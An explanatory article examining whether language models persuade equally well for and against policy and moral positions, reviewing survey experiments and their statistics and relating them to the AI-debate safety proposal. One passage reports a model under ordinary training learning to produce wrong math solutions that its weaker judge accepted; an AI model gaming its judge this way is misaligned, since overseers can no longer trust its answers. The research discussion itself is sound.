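# Whether language models persuade equally well for either side of a policy or moral issue

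## The question and why it matters for AI debate

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue either side of a political question when instructed to. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used this ability in an online survey experiment. In November 2025, they asked participants whether the US federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Participants then had a text conversation with one of four models, which was instructed to persuade opponents of the increase to support it and supporters to oppose it. In the plainest version of the experiment, the two sets of instructions differ only in the words "support" and "oppose".

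Both kinds of conversation changed minds, but which kind changed them more depends on the measure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, arguing for the increase had the larger effect when Chen and colleagues sorted the final answers into two categories, about 20 percentage points compared with about 16 for arguing against it. On the full five-point scale of agreement, arguing against it had the larger effect, 0.70 of a point compared with 0.41. The two measures can differ because a supporter who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" has moved on the scale without changing category. Each participant also heard the case for the side they had initially rejected, so the two cases had different audiences. A larger shift in one group could mean that the model argued better for that side, or only that those people were easier to persuade.

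It is harder than it sounds to establish whether a language model persuades equally well for either side of an issue. The answer matters in politics because a model that argued better for one party's positions would favour that party even if both parties had equal access to it. It also matters for debate, an AI safety proposal in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides which made the better case. Proponents of debate hope that the better side will tend to win. If a model can move people equally far in either direction, it is unclear why that would happen.

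### The basic persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design, which Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, a model tries to change their position, and they rate the statement again. The first rating is the baseline attitude, and the side that researchers tell the model to argue is its stance. In early studies, participants read a paragraph that a model had written. More recent studies use live conversation, so the model can ask what bothers a person about a policy and reply to that.

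A person's two ratings may differ for reasons other than the argument. People do not answer the same question identically twice, and some will shift because they have spent ten minutes thinking about the topic or have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Researchers therefore include a control group, which answers the same questions without encountering the argument. They assign people to the groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end that is too large to be luck must come from the argument. In the minimum-wage experiment, the control group watched a 30-second video on an unrelated topic. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes experiments with the same design, covering 19 models and 707 political stances, that measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between people who had talked with a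 model and a control group.

That difference is the attitude shift. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100. Write C for the control group's average, F for the average among people who heard the case for the policy, and A for the average among people who heard the case against it. Then:

- shift from the case for = F − C
- shift from the case against = C − A

Directional symmetry means that these two quantities are equal, so the control group's average lies exactly halfway between the other two. If C is 50, an F of 58 and an A of 42 are symmetric, with a shift of 8 points each way. An F of 62 and an A of 46 are asymmetric, because the case for the policy moved people 12 points and the case against moved them 4. The distance between F and A is 16 points in both examples. Without a control group, researchers would have only that distance and could not distinguish two equally strong cases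 from one strong case and one weak one. Real averages also have sampling error, so researchers need a statistical test designed to show that two shifts are equal, rather than just too close to tell apart.

To compare directions cleanly, an experiment must also randomise which stance a person hears, not only whether they hear one. In the minimum-wage experiment, participants' own opinions determined which stance they heard. Other experiments randomise something else, such as whether the persuader is an AI or a human. In one study reported by Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, people rated one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100 and then talked with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader. On average, the AI did better than every class of human persuader in the study, including elite debaters. This is strong evidence that models persuade well, but it does not show whether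 the AI did as well against a policy as for it.

All of these are experiments in one-sided persuasion. A single model argues a single stance, and no opponent answers it.

### AI debate and its premise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other on tasks that people cannot judge directly. A common way to train a system is to have people rate its answers, but this works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who cannot follow a proof of several thousand pages cannot tell that one lemma in it is wrong. An opposing system of equal ability might find the error, and if it is rewarded for winning the argument, it has a strong incentive to point the error out.

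In AI debate, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. A model trains by playing it many times against itself, and after training it can answer without a debate. In the original proposal, the debaters choose what to argue and may even give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters have more often assigned them opposite sides.

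Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second debater replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Two strong opponents pick out the line of argument that will decide the question and pursue it until they reach a statement the judge can assess, without listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali.

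The proposal rests on their premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their example about prime numbers shows why this might be true. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. If the total is false, the debater must also give a false count for at least one half of the range, and the opponent can say which. The debater then has to split that half in two, and one of those counts must be false as well. This continues until the debaters disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Lying is harder in this example because the dishonest debater has to invent a new false count at each step, and the opponent only has to identify it.

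Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. This complexity class includes every problem whose proposed solution the judge could check unaided and, most theorists believe, a great many more. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy, and they consider it an empirical question whether the premise holds in a given setting. They ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not forge any, and Irving and colleagues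 say explicitly that debate requires that debaters be unable to fake what they reveal to the judge.

There is some evidence that debate helps on questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a session with a single model arguing for one answer did not improve it. Results were mixed when weaker language models were the judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Under ordinary training, the model soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that argued against each solution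 largely prevented this.

Both teams got their good results on questions with known answers, which they had to use to keep score. But Kenton and colleagues think such methods are most needed for tasks without known answers, including "subjective value judgments and tradeoffs".

### When there is no answer to check

A debate about the $15 minimum wage is partly factual, and the premise still applies to that part. If one debater misreports a study of employment, the other can quote the study. But both debaters might agree that many workers would earn more and some others would lose their jobs, and still disagree about whether the increase is worth it. They would then be disagreeing about how much weight to give each group, and the judge can't check that the way one can check whether a number is prime. Neither debater would be lying, so neither would have a lie to refute, and the premise of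 debate would not apply.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in a photograph but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether argument could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They left experiments on value judgements to future work.

One way to carry the premise over is to redefine lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that a liar is someone who asserts what they believe to be false, whatever the facts. On this definition, a model can lie about a moral dilemma by arguing against the position it would otherwise take, and researchers can test whether doing so makes it less convincing. The experiment is sensible, but any advantage it finds belongs to the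 side the model already favours, even if that side is wrong.

The other way is to look at the arguments themselves. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, gives the reasoning that most people probably have in mind when they set up a debate: the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. In Heckett's example, a politician hears two economists and checks eight historical examples that they have submitted. Every example may turn out to support the economist who offered it. If one economist has many more such examples in reserve, that economist has the advantage of more ways to respond, but whether this affects the verdict depends on the rules for choosing a winner.

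A truth advantage is the extra persuasive force that comes from arguing the true side of a factual question, and a merit advantage is the equivalent for the better-supported side of a value question. Testing for a merit advantage requires a standard of support other than persuasiveness, because if the better-supported side were defined as the one that convinces more people, it would always have the advantage. The existence of a truth advantage also doesn't establish that a merit advantage exists. Even on reasoning questions with correct answers, Jones and colleagues found that models arguing for the truth did better than models arguing for a falsehood only when participants had been confident in their initial answer.

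### Three separate claims

Discussions of AI persuasion often slide between three claims:

- **Two-way persuasion:** a model can move people towards a position or away from it.
- **Directional symmetry:** it moves them equally far in both directions.
- **Indifference to merit:** how far it moves them does not depend on which side is better supported.

The minimum-wage experiment is good evidence that a language model can persuade people toward either side, but this does not imply that it persuades equally well for both. In the example of shifts of 12 and 4 points, the model persuades in both directions but is three times as effective in one.

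It is easier to miss that symmetry does not imply indifference to merit. Imagine an experiment on two policies. The evidence and arguments mostly favour the first and mostly tell against the second, and the model argues for and against each of them. These are invented shifts, in points on the 0–100 scale:

| | Shift from the case for | Shift from the case against |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the stronger case for it | 12 | 6 |
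| Policy with the stronger case against it | 6 | 12 |
| Average | 9 | 9 |

On average, the model persuades exactly as well for a policy as against it, but on each policy the better-supported side moves people twice as far. A researcher who reported only the averages in the bottom row would miss this merit advantage. Equal shifts on a single policy can also be misleading. If the control group already rates a policy at 90 on a 0-to-100 scale, the case for it can raise the rating by at most 10 points, while the case against it can lower the rating by up to 90.

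Larger opinion shifts toward one side don't prove that its position has more merit. A model might argue one party's positions more fluently, or the sample might contain more people who are open to them. Chen and colleagues found larger effects when models argued for the Democratic position on the two issues they studied. They consider several possible explanations, including the models, the participants, the recruitment and the choice of issues.

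### The inference from persuasion to debate

The argument from persuasion experiments to AI debate has more than one step, though people usually state it as one. In the short version, models persuade equally well for either side, so a debate between them gives the better-supported side no built-in advantage.

1. When a model argues alone, it moves people as far towards a position as away from it.
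2. This remains so whichever side is better supported.
3. Whatever moves people when one model argues alone also decides who wins when two models argue against each other.
4. So on a value question, debate gives the better-supported side no built-in advantage.

Persuasion experiments bear directly on the first step. Testing the second requires an independent measure of which side is better supported, which few experiments include. The third is a claim about the effect of adding an opponent. A model that argues alone can leave out the most damaging objection to its case, but in a debate its opponent has an incentive to raise it. Only experiments that present both cases to the same judge can show how much difference this makes.

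If the conclusion is correct, either side could win, and verdicts would depend on things like which model argued more skilfully, who spoke last, or what the judge thought beforehand. That might be tolerable in a single debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, in which a model debates repeatedly and learns whatever wins. On value questions, it would then learn from verdicts that carried no information about which side had the better case.

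## How to measure whether persuasion is equal in both directions

The argument from persuasion experiments to AI debate starts with the claim that a model moves people as far towards a position as away from it. Testing this claim requires measuring the model's effect in each direction and comparing the two, and the comparison is harder to get right than either measurement. Most researchers in this field set out to learn how persuasive models are, so their headline numbers are often weaker evidence about whether persuasion is equal in both directions than they appear.

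### The difference between the two effects

Let *f* be the average change in rating, after minus before, among people who heard the case for a policy. Let *a* be the same average among people who heard the case against it, and *c* the average in the control group. A positive number is a move towards the policy, so *a* will usually be negative. The two shifts defined earlier, each scored towards the side that the model argued, are then:

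- effect of the case for = *f* − *c*
- effect of the case against = *c* − *a*

Measuring each person's change in opinion instead of comparing final averages removes much of the noise, because opinions differ far more between people than they do within one person over ten minutes. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) measured opinions about feminism twice in a control group. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so the first accounted for about 88% of the variation in the second.

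The asymmetry is the effect of the case for minus the effect of the case against:

asymmetry = (*f* − *c*) − (*c* − *a*) = *f* + *a* − 2*c*

The asymmetry is zero if the two cases persuade equally well and positive if the case for is stronger. The control group's change, *c*, counts twice because it is the baseline for both effects. If chance differences in who is assigned to the control group make *c* one point too high, the case for looks one point weaker than it is and the case against one point stronger, so the asymmetry comes out two points too low.

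This matters for the standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. The square of the standard error is the variance. When groups consist of different people, their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight in the formula. The control group has a weight of 2, so its variance counts four times:

variance of asymmetry = var(*f*) + var(*a*) + 4 × var(*c*)

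If each of the three averages has a standard error of 1 point, the variance of the asymmetry is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and its standard error is √6, or about 2.45 points. Adding the variances of the two effects, which are 2 each, gives a variance of 4 and a standard error of 2.0. This is too small because the two effects share a control group and so are not independent. An estimated asymmetry of 4.4 points is 1.8 standard errors from zero by the correct formula, which is not enough to pass the usual test of significance, but it would pass at 2.2 standard errors if the variances were simply added.

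In this example, a single effect has a variance of 2 and the asymmetry has a variance of 6, so researchers need three times as many participants to measure the asymmetry as precisely as one effect. For a fixed number of participants, the most precise design puts half in the control group and a quarter in each of the other two groups, which lowers the asymmetry's variance by about 11% compared with three equal groups.

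For example, in the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, people in the UK rated whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10), some of them after a spoken conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Compared with the control group, conversations in which the model took the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved ratings 0.96 of a point towards that view (standard error 0.16). Conversations in which it took the view that feminism had gone too far moved ratings 0.38 of a point towards that view (standard error 0.12). The asymmetry is the difference, 0.58 of a point. Its standard error depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from the shared control group, but is at most about 0.26. The asymmetry is therefore at least about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

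### What goes wrong without a control group

Drift is any change in people's ratings that would have happened without the argument. In this invented example, both cases have a true effect of 5 points, and everyone also drifts 1 point towards the policy:

| Points towards the assigned side | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 5 | 5 |
| Contribution of drift | +1 | −1 |
| Change from before to after | 6 | 4 |

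Researchers who looked only at the change from before to after would conclude that the case for the policy was 50% stronger than the case against it. This false asymmetry is 2 points, twice the drift. Drift can also hide a real asymmetry. If the true effects were 6 points for the case for and 4 points for the case against, a drift of 1 point away from the policy would make both look like 5. The swing, or the distance *f* − *a* between the two groups, is 10 points in all of these examples. Without a control group, researchers can divide the swing between the two arguments only by assuming how much people would have drifted.

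This kind of drift occurred in the feminism experiment. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views and, judging by the published averages, moved about 0.2 of a point towards "not far enough" while doing so. Without a control group, the two effects would have looked like roughly 1.1 and 0.2 instead of 0.96 and 0.38, which would have greatly exaggerated the asymmetry without changing its direction. Frantzi and colleagues warn that the raw changes look different from the estimates against the control group for this reason.

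Some studies have no control group. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone and then, a week later, discuss the same dilemmas with a model. One version of the model argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. Nobody judged the dilemmas a second time without a model, so some of the change could have come from a week's reflection or from familiarity with the questions. Lyu and colleagues scored people's rule-based and consequence-based inclinations separately, and neither model detectably changed the inclination it was not promoting. This makes a large general drift less likely but does not rule it out, because an upward drift in one inclination could have cancelled a downward push from the opposing model.

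A team can also justify leaving out a control group by pointing to earlier experiments in which control participants barely changed. This is reasonable evidence when the question is whether a model persuades at all, since a drift of half a point hardly matters to a 12-point effect, but it is weaker evidence about symmetry. The same drift adds half a point to the measured effect for one side and subtracts half a point from the other, which creates a false asymmetry of a full point. The real asymmetry might be no larger than that.

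The result also depends on what the control group does. If its members record their own views on the topic, subtracting their change in opinion removes the effect of thinking about it, but that effect remains if they watch an unrelated video instead. If ten minutes' thought about the minimum wage makes people slightly more favourable to raising it, a comparison with the video group will make the case for raising it look more persuasive than it is and the case against look less persuasive.

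### Who hears which case

Even with a good control group, the two effects can be compared only if similar audiences heard the two cases. This depends on how researchers decide which case each person hears, and they have used three methods.

Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned people to hear one side or the other, regardless of what they already thought. With random assignment, differences between the two audiences cannot explain a difference in effects. The result still depends on the mix of opinions across the whole audience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports the AISI experiments on 707 political issues, found an average effect of 9.4 points overall but 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's side.

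Suppose, with invented numbers, that either case moves people who disagree with it by 15 points and people who agree with it by 5. If 70% of the audience supports the policy, the case for it moves the average by 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8 points, and the case against it by 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12 points. The case against shifts this audience more, even though neither case is better than the other, and the asymmetry would reverse if 70% opposed the policy. Reporting the effects separately by starting opinion shows whether an asymmetry comes from the makeup of the audience. In the feminism experiment, the average starting opinion was 4.7, close to the midpoint of 5, so a lopsided audience is not an obvious explanation for the result.

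**Always against the person's prior view.** In their minimum-wage experiment, Chen and colleagues had the model argue against what each participant already believed. This method suits someone who wants to know how many opponents a model could win over, but it measures symmetry poorly because the two cases have different audiences. Supporters of a policy may be more stubborn than its opponents, less interested in politics, or more trusting of AI. Researchers can adjust statistically for differences they measured, but they can't compare how the two cases work on the same people, because no supporter hears the case for the policy.

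When a study chooses the direction of persuasion based on each person's starting opinion, public opinion determines the size of the two groups. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued for stricter standards when a person's first moral rating was low and for leniency when it was high. The comparison for strictness had 26 people and the comparison for leniency had 47, so the estimated effect for strictness is less certain.

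Selecting people by their first rating also introduces regression to the mean. Some people give a very high rating partly by chance, so the group's second rating will on average be somewhat lower even if nobody argues with them. Very low ratings will rise on average for the same reason. When a model always argues against the prior view, both groups drift towards the model's side, which makes both effects look too large. Each group therefore needs a control group with the same starting opinions. The asymmetry is then calculated from four separate averages, each counted once, so if each has a standard error of 1 point, the asymmetry has a standard error of 2 points.

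**Researchers can randomise which side the model argues among undecided people.** *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that admitted only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomised which side the model took. Both cases get the same kind of audience, with similar room to move in either direction and no strong commitment to overcome. This is the cleanest of the three ways to compare the force of two cases. However, it can't predict how either case would affect people who have made up their minds, who may be most of the public on a polarised issue. A model might be good at winning over undecided people when it argues one side, and good at weakening the views of convinced people when it argues the other.

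### Points, room and categories

The simplest way to keep the ends of a rating scale from favouring one side is to choose issues on which opinion starts near the middle. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for the first ten stances they tested, picking ones with moderate public support. Researchers can also check whether the ends of the scale explain a result. Frantzi and colleagues repeated their analysis without people who held extreme opinions, and again with a statistical model designed for scales with a fixed minimum and maximum. Their results stayed largely the same.

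When opinion starts well away from the middle, there is no neutral definition of equal persuasion. Suppose a group's average support for a policy is 70 out of 100. An argument for the policy raises the average to 76, and an argument against, given to a similar group, lowers it to 56. In points, the argument against is more than twice as strong, 14 to 6. But support could rise by only 30 points and could fall by 70, so each argument moved it 20% of the available distance. Points are better for predicting where public opinion will end up. The share of available distance may be a better guide to how convincing each argument was, although this assumes that moving support from 90 to 95 is harder than moving it from 50 to 55, which is plausible but unproven.

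Reducing a scale to two categories can change the answer even more. In the minimum-wage experiment by Chen and colleagues, the case for the increase was more persuasive by the category count but less persuasive on the five-point scale for all four models, including Claude. An invented example shows how this reversal can happen. A model argues against a policy to 100 supporters. Sixty of them move from "strongly agree" to "agree", and ten move from "agree" to "neither". The model also argues for the policy to 100 opponents, and twenty of them move from "disagree" to "agree". Everyone else gives the same answer as before.

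| | Average movement on the five-point scale | People who changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Case against, to 100 supporters | 0.70 | 10 |
| Case for, to 100 opponents | 0.40 | 20 |

The case against moved many people a short way, most of whom remained supporters, while the case for moved a few people across the line into support. Counting how many people change category suits a question about a referendum, where it matters only which side people are on. It is a poor measure of how far arguments move people in general, because the count depends heavily on how many people started close to the line.

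How a study codes neutral answers can also create an asymmetry. If "neither agree nor disagree" counts as no support, the measure records a supporter's move to neutral but not an opponent's. Opposing arguments that each moved people to neutral would then get very different scores.

The apparent reversal in the minimum-wage data is also partly due to noise. For each model, the two cases' counts of supporters differ by less than one standard error. The gap on the full scale is clearer for some models, and Claude's is about 2.6 standard errors from zero. The scale therefore gives some evidence that the case against moved its audience further, but the count of supporters is too imprecise to show which case did better.

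### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A study that finds no statistically significant asymmetry has not shown that the model persuades equally well in both directions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result shows only that the data would not be surprising if the true difference were zero. They might be equally unsurprising if the true difference were large, especially in a small study. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the authors had relied on a non-significant result.

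Frantzi and colleagues checked whether people dropped out of the groups in the feminism experiment at different rates. This matters because if people who dislike one of the cases leave early, those who remain will look easier to persuade. The check gave a *p*-value of 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and they concluded that dropout was not systematically related to group. A non-significant result cannot support that conclusion by itself. Their conversation logs are better evidence, because they show that most of the people who dropped out never began a conversation and so could not have been reacting to what the model said.

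An equivalence test can show that an asymmetry is too small to matter, though no experiment can show that it is exactly zero. Researchers first choose the smallest asymmetry they would care about, preferably before they see the data. If they choose 3 points, they then test whether they can reject an asymmetry of +3 or more, and whether they can reject one of −3 or less. If they can reject both, they can conclude that the true value lies between −3 and +3. This procedure is called two one-sided tests. With each test at the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two bounds, so researchers only need to check that interval.

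An equivalence test and an ordinary significance test can together give four results. The numbers here are invented and the bounds are −3 and +3:

| Estimated asymmetry | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 | Equal for practical purposes |
| 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.1 to 7.9 | Different |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Different, but by too little to matter |
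| 1.0 | 2.45 | −3.0 to 5.0 | −3.8 to 5.8 | Undetermined |

The top and bottom rows have the same estimate, and neither is significantly different from zero, but only the top row is evidence of symmetry. The bottom row has the standard error from the earlier three-group example, so it is compatible both with perfect symmetry and with the case in favor being 5 points stronger.

In their first study, Costello and colleagues report a difference of 1.53 points between the two cases, with a 95% interval from −0.95 to 4.01. They rightly treat the far end of the interval as the bound that the data support. Their result therefore counts against an asymmetry of more than about 4 points, provided that people's views did not drift. If an asymmetry of 3 points would matter, the question is still open.

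The result of an equivalence test depends on its bounds, and persuasion research has no standard value for them. Lakens recommends deriving them from a theory or from practical costs and benefits. When neither is available, he suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough participants to detect, which at least shows that a small study can rule out only large effects. For debate, a sensible bound would be the smallest advantage that could change a judge's verdict, but nobody has established how many points on an attitude scale that is.

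Narrow bounds need very large samples. Lakens calculates that researchers need 429 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of showing that the groups differ by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, when there is no difference. For a tenth, they need 1,713 in each. An estimate of asymmetry that uses a shared control group has three times the variance of a two-group comparison, so the numbers rise to roughly 1,300 and 5,100 people in each of three groups. Adjusting for people's first ratings can reduce these numbers considerably.

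Isager and Fitzgerald give a non-technical introduction to an extension called three-sided testing, in which researchers test whether an effect lies below, inside or above the range of negligible values. This fits the problem closely because the case against a position may be meaningfully stronger, the two cases may be practically equal, or the case for it may be meaningfully stronger.

### One issue or many

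Suppose researchers test ten issues. On five of them the case for is 8 points stronger than the case against, and on the other five it is 8 points weaker, so the average asymmetry is zero. If the estimate for each issue has a standard error of 2.45 points, the average has a standard error of 0.77 and easily passes an equivalence test with bounds of ±3 points, even though one side has a large advantage on every issue. An average over issues can show that a model doesn't favour one direction overall, which matters to someone worried about a general political tilt. But it may be useless for a debate, which is always about a particular question.

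To detect differences that cancel out on average, researchers have to look at how much the asymmetry varies from issue to issue. Even if every issue were symmetric, estimates with a standard error of 2.45 points would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.45 points. Only variation beyond that reflects real differences between issues. For example, if the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25, of which chance accounts for about 6. The remaining 19 corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 4.4 points between issues.

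The number of issues also limits how far a result generalises. Adding a thousand participants to a study of two issues makes the estimates for those issues more precise, but does little to show whether the result holds for others. In the ten-issue example, the standard error of 0.77 is correct for the average of those ten issues. For a claim about issues in general, the standard error rises to about 2.8, because it must also include the uncertainty from which ten issues were chosen.

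To average asymmetries across issues, researchers also need to score every issue in a meaningful direction, such as left against right or change against the status quo. Whether an argument is "for" or "against" depends on how the statement is worded. Arguing for "the voting age should stay at 18" means arguing against "the voting age should be 16", so rewording the statement reverses the sign of the asymmetry. If researchers word their statements arbitrarily, positive and negative asymmetries will tend to cancel, and the average will be close to zero even if individual issues are very lopsided.

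A study can test a politically balanced set of issues without testing both sides of each one. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues used a politically balanced set of 707 issues. For much of the set, GPT-4o wrote two liberal and two conservative stances on each sub-topic. But on each issue, the persuading model argued for a stance fixed in advance. Comparing the liberal stances with the conservative ones would therefore mean comparing different statements, some of them easier to defend than others. The study is strong evidence of how persuasive models are across a wide range of political issues, but it doesn't show whether they could have argued the reverse of each stance equally well.

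### A checklist for reading a study

- **Control group:** Is there one, and what did its members do? If there is none, how much drift would it take to produce the reported asymmetry? The answer is half of the asymmetry.
- **Audience:** Did chance decide which case each person heard? If prior opinion decided it, the two effects describe different people.
- **Starting point:** Where was opinion before the conversation, and how much room did each case have?
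- **Measure:** Does the asymmetry keep its sign on the full scale and when the researchers count supporters?
- **Uncertainty:** Is there a standard error for the asymmetry itself, and does it allow for a shared control group?
- **Claims of equality:** Do the researchers state how large a difference they can rule out?
- **Issues:** How many are there, did the model argue both sides of each, and how much does the asymmetry vary between them?

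## Experiments on policies and candidates

On the minimum wage, the case against an increase moved people further on the five-point scale than the case for it. Chen and colleagues still conclude that models persuade better when arguing for a policy, because they also tested a second issue, whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition (the reduced fee that American state colleges charge state residents). The study had 6,157 participants in total. On both issues, the case for the policy is closer to the Democratic position than to the Republican one.

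### Two American policies

Averaged over the two issues, hearing the case for the policy raised the share of opponents who ended up supporting it by between 16.9 percentage points (Grok 4) and 26.2 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Hearing the case against raised the share of supporters who ended up opposing it by between 7.9 points (Grok 4) and 11.9 points (GPT-5). By this measure, every model was about twice as persuasive in the Democratic direction.

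The results differ greatly between issues, which the average does not show. In each cell below, the first number is the effect of the case for the policy and the second is the effect of the case against it. "Category" is the percentage-point change in the share of people on the model's side, and "scale" is movement on the five-point scale.

| Model | Tuition, category | Tuition, scale | Minimum wage, category | Minimum wage, scale |
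|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 / 7.1 | 0.96 / 0.21 | 20.1 / 16.2 | 0.41 / 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 / 9.1 | 0.65 / 0.37 | 17.5 / 14.0 | 0.52 / 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 / 5.2 | 0.76 / 0.21 | 15.2 / 13.4 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 / 4.9 | 0.57 / 0.17 | 13.3 / 10.2 | 0.32 / 0.56 |

On tuition, the case for the policy did better with every model and on both measures. The gap on the full scale was 3.1 to 8.2 standard errors, which chance cannot plausibly explain. On the minimum wage, the two measures gave conflicting results. Tuition accounts for 79% to 92% of the overall gap in the category measure, depending on the model.

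When Chen and colleagues average Claude's two directions, the same imbalance produces a standard error of 12.1 percentage points for tuition, compared with 1.4 for the minimum wage. They used a random-effects meta-analysis, which averages results and widens the standard error when the results disagree by more than chance would explain. With only two results that disagree strongly, the standard error is about half the distance between them, and half the distance between the tuition results of 31.4 and 7.1 is 12.15. Each direction separately has a standard error of only 2.3 points, so the large figure does not mean that the tuition experiment was imprecise.

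The way Chen and colleagues counted supporters does not explain the gap on tuition either. In an earlier study they scored any support for in-state tuition as 1 and opposition or indifference as 0, and they say they used the same measures again. If they applied this coding to people who began as supporters, a move to neutral counted as a success only for the case against, which still did worse. If they reversed the coding for supporters, as they did for the minimum wage in the earlier study, people had to switch sides for either case to count as a success. The same gap appears on the full scale, which does not depend on this choice.

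All four models share the same control group, so their results are not independent. If the few opponents of the minimum-wage increase in that group moved towards supporting it by chance, every model's case for the increase would appear less persuasive than it was. This matters little for tuition, where the gaps are large. On the minimum wage, only the gaps for Claude and Grok exceed two standard errors, and the agreement among the models adds less support than agreement among independent results would.

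The wording of the instructions can also change the balance between the two sides. Chen and colleagues told the models simply to persuade in half the conversations and to persuade with information in the other half. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 was about equally persuasive for and against a minimum wage increase, moving people 0.75 of a point for it and 0.78 against. With the information instruction, it moved them 0.29 for and 0.61 against. This change in the gap between the two sides is only about 1.7 standard errors on the full scale, though it is about 2.4 on the category measure. On tuition, all four models were more persuasive for the policy than against it under both instructions. GPT-5's results on a closely balanced issue may therefore depend partly on the prompt used.

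Claude declined to persuade the participant in only one conversation, where it discussed both sides instead. The models took on the task in all the others, although a model can agree to argue a position and still argue it badly.

Chen and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the larger effects in the Democratic direction:

- Models may be better at arguing for Democratic positions.
- People who hold conservative positions may be easier to persuade.
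- The conservatives who sign up for Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, may be unusual.
- The result may be an accident of the two issues they chose.

Any of the first three explanations, on its own, should produce a larger effect for the Democratic position on both issues. The full-scale results for the minimum wage show the opposite, so the choice of issues must matter a good deal, even if one of the other explanations also plays a part. The full-scale data fit another pattern equally well, in which the models moved people further when they argued against the more popular view. Participants on average favoured the higher minimum wage (about 4.1 on the five-point scale) and leaned against in-state tuition (about 2.6). Perhaps a popular position attracts more people who hold it without much conviction. Two issues are too few to separate this pattern from a partisan difference.

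Results from human campaigners offer some evidence that the issue matters more than the model. In the earlier study, which Chen and colleagues ran in August 2025 with 12,988 participants and an older set of models, the models argued only for in-state tuition and only against the minimum-wage increase, regardless of participants' existing views. The models shifted 20.3% of people on tuition and 13.6% on the minimum wage. A human advocate's video for in-state tuition shifted 13.5%, and a campaign advertisement against the minimum-wage increase, which some of the same researchers had tested before, shifted about 5.9% after an adjustment for differences between the samples. Humans, like the models, were more persuasive with the Democratic case on tuition than with the Republican case on wages. This comparison is only suggestive because it spans two issues and two surveys, but it gives no reason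 to attribute the gap to something peculiar to language models.

### Harris and Trump

In the largest study of candidates, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025), 2,306 Americans talked with a model randomly assigned to support either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation. Half the conversations were about policy and half about the candidates' personal qualities, and each participant chose the policy or quality that mattered most to them.

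Figures reported in the press suggest that the model argued better for Harris. Czarnek told the news service Science in Poland that, in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump.

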